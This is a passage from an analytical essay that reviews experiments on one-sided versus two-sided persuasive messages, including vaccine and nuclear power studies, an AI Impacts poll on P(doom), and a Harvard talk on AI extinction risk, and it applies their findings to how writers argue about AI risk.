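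An experiment on vaccine messages shows how far a new result can depart from the average. *Impact of Refutational Two-Sided Messages on Attitudes Toward Novel Vaccines* (Okuno, Arai and colleagues, 2022) tested all three message types on 1,184 people in Japan, all of whom also read an attack message about side effects. Among participants asked about a vaccine for an invented severe disease, the one-sided group was less willing to be vaccinated than either two-sided group. The nonrefutational message, which said that 15–30% of recipients have side effects without rebutting the concern, thus did better than the one-sided message, though it usually does worse. The prediction interval for sidedness is wide enough that such reversals should be expected.

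O'Keefe and Hoeken advise message designers to "play the odds" but expect a small gain at best. For someone writing about AI risk, this means refuting objections rather than ignoring them, but not relying on refutation to convince skeptics.

The same review suggests that an author's time is better spent adding evidence, which had an average r of .225 and a prediction interval of .040 to .395. The only other choice with an interval entirely above zero was a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener before restating the offer. The effect of adding evidence may also explain part of refutation's advantage, since a reply to an objection is an extra argument.

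O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that researchers may not have found the right moderators yet, because meta-analysts can only sort studies by features that the original reports describe. Education and initial attitude are easy to record, but it is harder to record how good each reader thought the answers were and whether the message answered the reader's actual objection. Studies that sort readers only into supporters and opponents would tend to miss any effect of this match between answer and objection. The Army's program, for example, failed to answer the objection of the soldiers who were counting on Russian help.

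### Whether fair argument costs persuasion

O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* compares the standards of good argument with the evidence on what persuades, and finds little sign that arguing fairly, including addressing objections openly, makes messages less persuasive. If it did, people who warn about AI would have to choose between honesty and influence.

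One standard is that an arguer should state the conclusion clearly. Persuaders sometimes leave it implicit to avoid seeming pushy, but across 17 studies, messages with an explicit conclusion were more persuasive, with an r of about .10. The effect was similar for audiences who opposed the conclusion and those who favored it, and for less and more educated audiences. Another standard is to lay out one's support, even though this gives readers more to attack. The average effect on persuasion was an r of about .07 for naming the sources of information and about .14 for giving fuller arguments.

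The third standard is to defend one's view against objections, and the relevant evidence is the .08 effect for refutational messages. O'Keefe argues that mentioning an objection without answering it doesn't meet this standard, because it doesn't defend the view. On this view, the −.05 effect for nonrefutational messages doesn't show that meeting the standard reduces persuasion. O'Keefe claims only that these particular good practices don't generally reduce persuasion and often increase it slightly, not that dishonest tactics never work.

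Two-sided messages also vary in how accurately they describe the objection. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read dialogues in which one speaker gave two arguments for a charity and a second speaker argued for a different charity. Before making that case, the second speaker restated the first speaker's position accurately, distorted it, or didn't restate it.

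Participants trusted the second speaker 0.35 to 0.39 points less on a seven-point scale when the speaker distorted the position than when the speaker restated it accurately or didn't restate it. They also rated the distorting response about 0.7 points less reasonable. But they trusted a speaker who restated the position accurately no more than one who didn't restate it, and persuasion didn't differ significantly among the three versions.

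The second speaker never answered the first speaker's arguments, so even the accurate version was closer to a nonrefutational message than a refutational one. That trust did not increase therefore agrees with O'Keefe's result for nonrefutational messages outside advertising. Persuasion did not suffer, perhaps because everyone had already read the opposing arguments and restating them gave no new reason to disagree. Machine learning researchers who already know the objections to AI risk may likewise give an author little credit for describing them fairly, but they could well notice if she gets them wrong.

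Honesty and persuasion still conflict when a writer knows a serious objection that she can't answer well. She can leave it out, pretend to refute it, or admit that it stands. O'Keefe's averages suggest that admitting it would persuade about five fewer readers in a hundred than leaving it out, though this figure comes from audiences who may not have known the objection beforehand. She could also weaken her conclusion until the objection no longer defeats it. For example, if she can't answer the objection that current methods may not lead to human-level AI, she could argue that researchers should prepare in case they do.

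## Balanced messages on nuclear power and vaccines

Writers who admit an objection they can't answer may gain their readers' trust but lose some of their agreement. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, measured both outcomes in two randomized experiments with British adults, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on a new nuclear power plant.

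For each experiment, the researchers took a text that favored the technology and was based on official material, then rewrote it to follow five rules for communicating evidence. Under these rules, experts should inform rather than persuade, give both benefits and drawbacks, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and correct likely misperceptions in advance. Three of the paper's five authors had helped write the rules, so they had some stake in the outcome, but the team registered its main measures before the experiments.

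### The persuasive and balanced texts

The vaccine experiment took place in April 2021, before most people under 50 in the UK could get the vaccine. The main comparison involved 1,959 unvaccinated adults. The persuasive text, a shortened page from the National Health Service website, encouraged readers to get vaccinated and called the vaccines safe and effective. It listed minor side effects but not how common they were.

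The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's own choice. It gave results from a typical trial, including the number of COVID-19 cases with and without the vaccine and the frequency of common side effects. It said that efficacy varied between vaccines and that nobody knew how long protection would last. It also explained why regulators had reviewed the vaccines so quickly and said that the vaccines don't alter DNA or affect fertility.

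In the nuclear experiment, 1,034 adults read one of two texts. The persuasive text drew on two government policy documents. It said that nuclear power was a reliable source of low-carbon energy, that building the plant could create 10,000 jobs, and that the industry had committed to cutting construction costs by 30%. The balanced text kept these benefits but added that nuclear power costs more per unit of energy than renewables, and that safe operation and long-term waste storage are difficult. It gave ranges for energy costs and described the job figures as low-quality estimates. It also corrected the belief that nuclear plants emit carbon when they generate power.

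Neither balanced text is quite a two-sided message, because both left the decision to the reader.

Before reading the message, participants reported their beliefs about the technology. Afterwards they rated how trustworthy, accurate and reliable the information was, and how trustworthy its unnamed producers were. They also reported how angry they felt and how much they had criticized the message in their heads while reading. Finally, they said whether they would take a vaccine or support the plant.

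### Who trusted the balanced texts more

| Average rating | Vaccines, persuasive | Vaccines, balanced | Nuclear, persuasive | Nuclear, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.39 | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Trust in its producers (1–7) | 5.16 | 5.28 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| Mental criticism (1–7) | 2.83 | 2.77 | 3.48 | 3.41 |
| Anger (0–100) | 17.5 | 15.5 | 25.8 | 28.2 |

Only the two differences in trust on nuclear power are statistically significant, and both are small. The vaccine data are good evidence that the average difference in trust in the information was close to zero. Under the paper's assumptions about how large a difference might be, these data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

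For both technologies, people with more doubts trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one, a pattern the averages don't show. The paper's regression results imply that someone one standard deviation less favorable to nuclear power than average trusted the balanced text about 0.6 points more, while someone one standard deviation more favorable trusted the two about equally. For vaccines, the results imply that the less favorable person trusted the balanced text about 0.3 points more, and the more favorable person trusted the persuasive text about 0.1 points more.

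The vaccine result is limited evidence about opponents, because most of that sample already believed the vaccines were safe and effective. Someone one standard deviation below the average was near the midpoint of the scale, and so was undecided rather than opposed. In the nuclear sample, someone the same distance below the average had a clearly unfavorable view.

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication of these experiments. The closest recent work is Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, which shares one author with the earlier paper. They tested only the disclosure of uncertainty. They predicted that it would lower trust more when the evidence agreed with what people already believed, and concluded that the effect did depend on this agreement. This suggests that disclosing uncertainty,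 even without mentioning the other side's arguments, may account for some of the pattern Kerr and colleagues found.

Supporters of vaccines and nuclear power barely minded the persuasive texts, contrary to the discounting hypothesis. Doubters mentally argued back less when they read the balanced texts, by about 0.4 points for nuclear power and 0.1 for vaccines, which fits the elaboration account. If arguing back keeps opponents from changing their minds, these doubters should have ended up more favorable to the technology.

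### Whether the more trusted text was more persuasive

People who read the persuasive nuclear text supported the new plant significantly more than those who read the balanced one, and this gap did not depend on their earlier beliefs. Doubters trusted the balanced text more and argued with it less, but there was no sign that it won more of their support. On vaccines, people had similar intentions to get vaccinated whichever text they read, and this was true of both doubters and supporters.

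The balanced nuclear text was trusted more than the persuasive one but left readers less supportive of nuclear power. With vaccines, the extra trust among doubters did not make them more willing to be vaccinated. Support for nuclear power and intention to be vaccinated were secondary outcomes, and neither experiment had a group that read nothing. Kerr and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the persuasive nuclear text raised support, the balanced one lowered it, or both.

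The content of the texts probably explains part of the difference between the topics. The balanced nuclear text included real drawbacks without rebutting them. A reader who hadn't known that nuclear power costs more than renewables gained a reason to oppose the plant. Much of what the researchers added to the vaccine text supported vaccination, including trial results and replies to rumors about DNA and fertility. This fits the meta-analyses, in which objections helped when the author answered them and hurt when the author didn't. The gain in trust on nuclear power is more surprising, since O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, unanswered objections did not raise credibility on average.

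The homeopathy experiments show a similar drawback. In the third experiment of *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, three of the four two-sided versions changed significantly fewer believers' minds than the scientific consensus alone. The exception began with the favorable studies and then asked readers how much they trusted the research. All four versions gave believers some evidence for homeopathy, so it is not surprising that many kept their belief.

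Kerr and colleagues cite two papers from 2021 that differ on whether trust and agreement rise together. The title of one, by Petersen and colleagues, reports that openness about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines "decreases acceptance but increases trust". The title of the other, by Steijaert and colleagues, reports that communicating scientific uncertainty increased both trust in scientists and people's intention to donate. In Younis's experiments, speakers lost trust by distorting an opponent's view but were no less persuasive.

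### Writing for both trust and agreement

These experiments can't show which part of the balanced text increased trust or which part reduced support, because Kerr and colleagues changed everything at once to measure the combined effect of the five rules. Readers may have liked the drawbacks, the ranges, the corrections, or being left to decide for themselves. The balanced vaccine text was also nearly twice as long as the persuasive one (542 words against 289), although the nuclear texts were about equal in length.

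Someone writing about AI risk would probably want to keep the openness and still argue for a conclusion. Kerr and colleagues note that an author could include all the information the rules call for and also recommend a decision, but they didn't test this. Adding a recommendation might recover much of the lost support if the balanced nuclear text lost it by not making one. A recommendation would help less if the loss came from the cost and the waste, and the author would then need good answers on both.

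Suppose a writer argues that companies should slow down AI development but admits that current methods may never produce human-level AI. A skeptical researcher might trust her more for admitting this, but also feel more confident that no slowdown is needed. The writer could reply that the burden of preparing is small compared with the possible harm, or that companies should slow down only if their systems pass certain tests. Either reply would connect the admission to her conclusion, whereas the balanced nuclear text left readers to weigh the drawbacks themselves.

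Uncertainty may be harder to communicate without losing trust. Kerr and colleagues' review of earlier research found that giving a numerical range usually doesn't reduce trust. But some studies have found that very wide ranges or vague statements of uncertainty do, and readers tend to trust claims less when the evidence is labeled low quality. Estimates of P(doom) vary enormously, and much of the disagreement comes from judgment rather than measurement. An honest account of AI risk would therefore have to disclose the kinds of uncertainty that seem most likely to reduce trust.

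Trust might still help later if it makes a reader more willing to read the author's next essay, or to believe her when new evidence appears. Kerr and colleagues measured everything in the same session, so their experiments can't show whether this happens. They also didn't expose anyone to counterarguments afterwards. Support gained by leaving out the drawbacks might fade once readers heard about them, as the students' belief about the Soviet bomb did.

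Lower support isn't necessarily a failure, either. If people support a nuclear plant less because they now know what it costs, a writer who set out to inform them has succeeded. An advocate who counts this as a loss should at least notice that her aim depends on readers not knowing a relevant fact.

### Admitting a flaw in one's own work

The balanced texts described the drawbacks of a technology. Admitting a weakness in one's own research is more personal, and it can raise some parts of an author's credibility and lower others.

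*Disclose your flaws!* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2016) tested how readers judge a science blogger who admits an error. Participants saw criticism of the work from either the blogger or another expert, according to notes on a talk by Bromme (*Rainer Bromme on trust in science*). Readers thought a blogger who admitted an error had less expertise but more integrity than one who didn't.

Kerr and colleagues measured trust in the producers with a single question, which is a weakness because the answers would not distinguish perceived honesty from perceived competence. The balanced nuclear text might have made its producers seem more honest, more competent, or both.

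In five more recent experiments with 2,420 participants, the psychologist Adam Fetterman and his team studied responses to scientists whose findings had turned out to be wrong (University of Houston, *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It*, January 2026). When scientists admitted the mistake, participants trusted them more and were more willing to support federal funding for their research than when scientists refused to admit it or said nothing.

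These participants were judging how a scientist responded to a known mistake. Denying a mistake that people already know about looks bad, so admitting it has an obvious advantage. Some AI risk authors are in this position because they made public forecasts that turned out wrong and that their critics remember. They have more to gain from admitting the mistake than an author who volunteers a weakness that nobody has noticed.

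### Openness on moral questions

Xu and Petty (2021), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, studied people who read a one-sided or two-sided message against their own position. They measured how far each person's attitude rested on beliefs about right and wrong, and how open the person was to the contrary position after reading the message. The two-sided message had a larger advantage among people whose attitudes had a stronger moral basis. This held both for an issue that divided society fairly evenly and for one with a clear majority opinion.

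In *People on opposite sides*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Young draws the practical lesson that advocates should show respect for the reasons behind the other view while arguing for their own. This seems sensible, but people can be open to a view without agreeing with it. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* also points out that some of the openness questions in Xu and Petty's later work measure little more than whether people liked the message.

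Placement may also matter. In that later work, acknowledging the reader's side was more effective at the end of the message than at the beginning. But the version that put it first opened by saying that the author would explain why face masks are important. Readers who disagreed knew early on that the message would argue against their view, which may have weakened the effect of the acknowledgment.

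The finding on moral attitudes may apply more to skeptics whose objection is partly moral, such as researchers who think warnings about extinction distract from people AI is already harming, than to those who think the technical argument for extinction risk is wrong. However, Xu and Petty later found similar gains in openness for strong attitudes without a moral basis.

### From the public to AI specialists

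Kerr and colleagues recruited members of the public through an online panel. Their education doesn't set them far apart from AI researchers, since 57% of the vaccine sample and 44% of the nuclear sample had at least a bachelor's degree, but few can have worked on vaccines or reactors. They had to judge an unnamed source largely by how the text was written, whereas machine learning researchers can check many of the claims in a message about AI risk and may already have an opinion of its author. If they find a technical mistake, a balanced tone is unlikely to help much.

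Some of the nuclear readers were probably learning about the plant's drawbacks for the first time, but she already knows the main objections to AI risk. An author who acknowledges those objections might therefore lose less support than the balanced nuclear text did, and also gain less trust.

The biggest difference from AI risk messages may be the direction of the message. Both persuasive texts promoted a technology to doubters who worried about it, whereas an AI risk message warns about a technology and its doubters include people who build it. Kerr and colleagues mention as a limitation that they tested only messages in favor of vaccines and nuclear power. A closer parallel would be a text about the dangers of nuclear power written for the engineers who run the plants.

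## The AI Impacts poll, with and without counterarguments

The closest thing to a test on AI risk itself is an informal 2024 poll by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her coauthor Nathan Young. They had written up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity and wanted to know whether the American public would also be unmoved by the ones they found weakest. The first results confused them because people who read an argument for worrying about AI lowered their P(doom) far more often than they raised it.

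Grace and Nathan Young came to think the cause was the list of counterarguments under each argument. Grace described the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, where she called the poll "small and scrappy" and said it had no careful analysis or error checking.

### What the participants read

The pair recruited about 570 Americans through Positly, an online service that finds survey participants, and ran four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants first gave their P(doom), defined as the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their P(doom) again.

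Ten of the eleven arguments were real, and the other was a control. The researchers introduced the control, like the rest, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

The real arguments appear with their counterarguments in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a page on the group's wiki. The one about competent AI agents with bad goals goes roughly like this:

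> People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Nobody will work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals. AI systems will then control most of the future and steer it in ways that are bad for people.
>
> Counterarguments:
>
> - It is unclear that AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for us.
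> - There are many forms of power, and competence may not beat all the others in the end.
> - The argument seems to apply to corporations too, so somebody needs to explain why they aren't an existential risk.

Nothing follows the third counterargument except the names of people who probably endorse the argument. The whole list has 20 counterarguments to its ten arguments, and no replies to any of them. A longer page on this one argument, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, has seven counterarguments and again no replies. (An x-risk is an existential risk.)

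The version with counterarguments was therefore nonrefutational, and quite an extreme case. Its objections were more than half as long as the argument and came after it, so people read them last before the questions. In the off-switch example at the start, the objection was one sentence in the middle of the message.

### What happened to their estimates

Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. In the main round of 500, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their P(doom), 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments. The table's head counts for the main round are calculated from these rounded percentages.

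| | With counterarguments | Without (main round) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 500 |
| Raised P(doom) | 7 (17.5%) | about 100 (20%) |
| Lowered P(doom) | 21 (52.5%) | about 75 (15%) |
| Kept it the same | 12 (30%) | about 325 (65%) |
| Raised minus lowered | −35 points | +5 points |

About the same share of people raised their estimate in both columns. If the 40 had behaved like the 500, about 8 of them would have raised their estimate, 6 would have lowered it and 26 would have kept it. Instead, 15 more than that lowered it and 14 fewer kept it. The counterarguments may have lowered the estimates of people who would otherwise have kept them, without affecting the people whom the argument persuaded. The totals can't confirm this, because they would be the same if the counterarguments had also led some people to keep an estimate they would have raised, and as many others to raise one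 they would have kept.

Grace doesn't report any significance tests, so the calculations that follow are new and use only her published totals. A sign test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would be by chance. It leaves out the 12 people who didn't move and treats each of the other 28 as equally likely to go up or down. Of the 2²⁸ possible outcomes (about 268 million), about 1.68 million, or 0.63%, have 7 or fewer people going up. Doubling this to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives p = 0.013.

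So luck is an unlikely explanation, but if just two of the 21 had gone up instead of down, p would have been about 0.09, which most researchers would not have called significant.

The same test on the main round, with about 100 people going up and 75 going down, gives a p-value of about 0.07. Because the percentages are rounded, the exact value could be on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff. The one-sided arguments may have raised concern slightly or had no effect.

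The difference between the rounds is clearer than either result alone. Among people who changed their number, 25% raised it with counterarguments and 57% raised it without them. If the true shares were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 tries. The gap corresponds to an r of roughly −.3, several times the average of −.06 that Allen found for nonrefutational messages. The true effect is probably smaller, since people tend to notice and write about small surveys when the results happen to be extreme.

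### Other explanations for the drop

The main worry is the lack of random assignment, rather than chance. Grace and Nathan Young changed the survey between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so the two columns of the table describe different people answering at different times, and possibly in different ways.

Some people typed their answers as a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Grace found that people changed their answers much more with a slider, in both directions. She attributed this to the difficulty of hitting the same number again without remembering it. Of the 40 people, 70% changed their answer, compared with 35% in the main round. Sliders could explain much of that difference, but Grace doesn't say which format the 40 people used.

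Slider error doesn't explain the direction of the changes nearly as well. People who try to repeat an answer and miss should go too high about as often as too low. Those who start near zero have more room to err upward than downward, so careless answers should, if anything, drift upward.

Estimates might also fall simply because people answer the question twice. Most members of the public have probably never put a number on human extinction, and they might lower a hasty first answer after a few minutes of thought. A reader who commented on the AI Impacts post suspected that people's first answers were higher than their real beliefs. The reader thought the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected an 11% chance of extinction, which was the median answer across the poll. But participants in the main round also answered twice, and slightly more of them raised their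 estimates than lowered them, so repetition would have to lower answers strongly in one round and not in the other.

One of the arguments might have lowered estimates even without counterarguments. The argument from expert opinion was that the typical expert often gives a substantial probability, such as 5%, to extinction or similar disempowerment. (The range in the blog version, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is 0.4% to 5%.) The same commenter pointed out that these numbers could lower people's estimates, and a participant who began at 20% would have good reason to go lower after reading that experts say 5%. In the main round, this argument did worst of all eleven at raising P(doom). But it can't account for much of the drop among the 40. If the arguments were spread evenly, only about four people read it, and even if all four lowered their estimates, 17 others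 lowered theirs and 7 raised theirs.

The order of the rounds gives some support to the pair's own explanation. Grace writes that they cut the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds and that estimates rose overall in both, which suggests that the third round had counterarguments again. If estimates fell each time the counterarguments were included and rose each time they were cut, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. But Grace gives no separate figures for the first and third rounds, and the 40 people may come from both. Only about 30 participants were outside the main round and those 40, so at least one of the reversals must depend on very few people.

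The counterarguments are still the most likely cause. Unlike most of the other explanations, they fit the direction of the change, and messages that raise counterarguments without refuting them tend to persuade less than one-sided ones. The size of the drop is much less certain, because the slider, the order of the text and chance could all have added to it.

### What the music argument revealed

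The results for the control argument show that some of the poll's measures deserve little trust. Participants rated this argument, which was about music, the third most compelling of the eleven, ahead of eight real arguments for AI risk. All eleven had average ratings between 2 and 3 out of 5.

Those ratings may be more reasonable than they seem. The survey asked only how compelling people found "this argument", without saying what it was supposed to prove, and the music argument is a good argument that AI will contribute to music. The same ambiguity may explain why many people in the first round rated an argument as fairly compelling and then lowered their P(doom). They could have thought the argument was good but the counterarguments were better.

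Changes in P(doom) seem to be a better measure, since they put the music argument third from the bottom. Grace also says that the arguments she and Nathan Young considered worst did roughly worst. Apart from the control, these were the arguments about AI systems nobody understands, large impacts in general, and competition between many parties. All three ended up in the bottom four of the ten real arguments, which would happen by chance only one time in 30, assuming the pair had chosen their least favorites before seeing the results. The arguments that raised P(doom) most were about human activity getting out of hand, for example through dangerous new technologies or changes too fast to control. Arguments about AI agents with bad goals ranked lower.

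The finer ranking means very little. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. At the overall rates, about 9 of them would raise their estimate and 7 would lower it, so two or three people could move an argument several places. Extreme answers add noise too. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then went from 26% to 0%, explaining that some people expect AI to turn out badly but most expect it to be good. In a group of 45, that answer alone would lower the average by almost 0.6 points, nearly half the average effect of the real arguments.

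The buttons add a different kind of error. Grace and Nathan Young replaced each range with something like its geometric mean so they could average it with the other answers. The 1–5% button became about 2%, and the 5–25% button became about 11%. A person whose real estimate went from 4% to 6% would count as rising 9 points, while one who went from 6% to 24% would count as unchanged. Errors of that size make an average rise of 1.3 points hard to interpret.

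The 1.3-point change is even harder to interpret because the music readers also answered the question twice. The effect of the arguments is the 1.3 points minus the average change among music readers, which Grace doesn't report. The counterarguments had no control of their own. Putting irrelevant counterarguments under a real argument would have tested whether people were responding to the content of the objections or just to the sight of a list.

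Grace and Nathan Young published the individual responses and invited others to analyze them. A useful first check would be to compare people who used the same answer format with and without counterarguments. This would rule out the slider as an explanation for any difference, but it wouldn't make up for the lack of random assignment.

### Answering each counterargument

The commenter who doubted people's first answers also found it embarrassing that adding counterarguments could reverse the result, and proposed following each counterargument with a response. This would make the nonrefutational message refutational. The commenter could imagine the responses reversing the result again, but hoped they would cancel the effect of merely seeing a counterargument and leave the effect of the argument. Readers would also understand the subject better than if the survey had omitted the objections.

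A reply to the corporations objection was already available. On LessWrong, in the comments on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reader argued that some corporations could in fact threaten humanity if nobody kept them in check. Another asked whether the same checks wouldn't work on AI. The first reader answered that governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which can afford to pay teams of accountants, and that anyone with general AI could spend far more intelligence on finding loopholes. In the survey, the reply might have looked like this:

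> Corporations do sometimes pursue goals that harm the public, and governments struggle to control them. A large company can already hire enough accountants to find gaps in tax law. A company run by highly capable AI systems could find gaps faster than regulators could close them.

This reply at least gives a reason why AI might be harder to control than a corporation. It doesn't show that the result would be extinction, so a careful reader might accept it and still think the objection has some merit.

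Nobody seems to have rerun the poll with replies. If replies cancelled the objections, as the commenter hoped, the result would look like the main round, where slightly more people went up than down and the average rose by 1.3 points. That would be a modest gain for the work of writing 20 replies. Replies could also more than cancel the objections, as they did by a small margin on average in the older experiments.

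The writer also has to decide where to stop, because a reply can attract objections of its own. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a response to the list, deliberately omits rebuttals to its counterarguments and replies to those rebuttals. An advocate will naturally want to stop after her own reply, but a reader who can think of the next objection will notice, and may not be much more impressed than if she had stopped after her original argument.

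It would probably be better to answer a few strong objections than all 20. Another LessWrong commenter thought the list's counterarguments were "consistently bad" and gave a stronger one against the idea that nobody will work out how to give AI systems acceptable goals. The commenter argued that today's language models learn from human writing and already have a fairly sophisticated understanding of human motives. That objection was not among the three under the argument about competent agents. A machine learning researcher who had it in mind might have decided, like the soldiers who were counting on Russian help, that the most important point was missing.

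Grace, at least, must have known of stronger criticism. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) had already set out the gaps she saw in the usual argument for AI risk. The wiki entries may be short because little fits in a bullet point. A survey participant who spends a minute on the page can't take in a long exchange. But a short objection without its supporting reasons may seem weak to a specialist and still make a member of the public doubt the argument.

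### Whether lower concern is a failure

The version with counterarguments failed badly as a way to raise people's P(doom), but it could still have helped them form a sensible estimate if they had good reason to lower theirs.

Suppose a reader thinks that doom from competent AI agents requires three things: people build systems with goals, the goals are bad for us, and the systems become powerful enough to achieve them. She gives the first a 60% chance and each of the others 60% if the earlier ones hold, so the chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. She then reads that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have bad goals. If she hadn't considered this and now gives the second step 40%, her estimate should fall to about 14%. In the poll, she would have counted as moving the wrong way, even though she understood the argument and found a weak step in it.

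The longer wiki page calls this argument "suggestive but not watertight" and concludes only that the risk is not negligible. If a participant lowered her estimate from 50% to 15%, the page would support her new view at least as well as her old one.

Participants also started with a high average P(doom) of 24%, about ten points above the average among AI researchers in the 2023 survey, though the questions were not identical. Agreeing with researchers does not make an estimate right, but it would be odd to call it a failure of communication when members of the public move closer to the researchers' typical estimate.

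There is also reason to expect people who have heard only the case for AI risk to find it too convincing. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) attributes his unease about very high estimates, such as 80% by 2070, partly to selection effects in which arguments people discover and pass on, though he still thinks the risk is important. If worried people spend years refining arguments for the risk while unworried people work on other things, the arguments in circulation will favor the risk more strongly than the evidence does. Reading some counterarguments would then correct this imbalance a little.

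That defense doesn't cover everyone who lowered their estimate. Some may have seen a list of objections and assumed that experts had refuted the argument, without weighing the objections themselves. Several of the counterarguments are only that something is unclear, which is a reason to be less sure of the argument but not to go to 0%. And when an author knows a good reply and leaves it out, readers may lower their estimates for a reason the author could have shown was weak. This misleads them in the opposite direction from leaving out the objection.

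Machine learning researchers who doubt AI risk probably wouldn't react as the 40 did. A skeptic who starts at 1% can hardly lower her estimate, and she likely knows most of the 20 counterarguments already. If a nonrefutational message failed to persuade her, it would more likely leave her estimate unchanged than lower it, and a poll that counts only how many people raised or lowered their estimates would show this as no effect.

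A fall in P(doom) also doesn't necessarily mean that a reader has rejected the message. The reader who went from 22% to 14% still thinks there is about a one-in-seven chance of disaster. If the message had concluded that AI risk is a serious problem, she could accept that conclusion as firmly as before.

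## Live exchanges on AI risk at Harvard and the Munk Debates

Participants in the AI Impacts poll read objections that nobody answered. At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, an advocate answered objections in front of an audience, and far more people raised their P(doom) than lowered it. Two advocates had debated two opponents on the same subject nearly three years earlier at the Munk Debates, a public debate series in Toronto, and the audience shifted slightly toward the opponents.

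### The Harvard event

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard. He wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, hosted the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the evening and the poll they took of the audience.

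Soares spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then talked with him for about 35 minutes. He drew out Soares's arguments and raised counterarguments and common questions he had collected beforehand from colleagues in and outside academia and from people who work on AI safety. One counterargument was that large language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data and so may be better at interpreting human goals. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

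About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey before the event and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who had answered both. For the main question, people gave their P(doom) on the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%". The averages use the midpoint of each range.

The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. If the 35 who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 8,000 times, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

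People also became more confident in their estimates after hearing 35 minutes of conversation that included objections, with the average rising from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Those who raised their P(doom) tended to gain confidence too, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but confidence could also rise because an articulate speaker had an answer to every objection. Nobody tested whether the new estimates held up against later counterarguments, a test Lumsdaine and Janis did run with their students.

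### What could have caused the rise

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether raising objections helped. An hour of one-sided argument might have worked better or worse. Kestin and Soares also polled the audience only before the talk and after the questions, not in between, so the 13-minute talk might have produced the whole rise, and the conversation might have added nothing or even reversed some of it.

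Even the effect of the whole event is uncertain, because people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone may feel expected to give a higher number. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The ranges also distort small changes, as the buttons in the AI Impacts poll do, so going from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points.

The results leave out half the audience. Forty people answered only the first survey. The overall rise would disappear only if at least 23 more of them moved down than up, which is hard to believe when only 6 of the other 89 moved down. But if people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the true rise was smaller than the published one.

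The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. The audience's average P(doom) was about ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023, although the assumption of unimpeded development probably raised the audience's figure. Kestin and Soares found that starting estimates didn't significantly predict whose views changed. This is weak evidence against treating skeptics differently, because few people in the room are likely to have started with estimates as low as those of most machine learning researchers.

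The 25 people affiliated with academia didn't differ significantly from the other 64 on any measure either. This is a weak test of whether education matters, since most people who attend an evening science lecture at Harvard are probably well educated, whatever their job.

Both people on the stage wrote the paper. Soares had an interest in showing that his talk worked, though simple counts like 29 and 6 leave little room for biased analysis. Kestin's role may matter more, because he chose the objections and no independent judge assessed whether they were the strongest or whether Soares answered them well.

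### The ten self-described experts

The second survey asked how much people had heard or read, before that day, about arguments that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. The less familiar people were, the more often they moved up. (The head counts here come from the published percentages.)

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
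| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 3 (10%) | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 1 (3%) | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 (20%) | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing at all about the arguments, and the totals imply that this person moved up.

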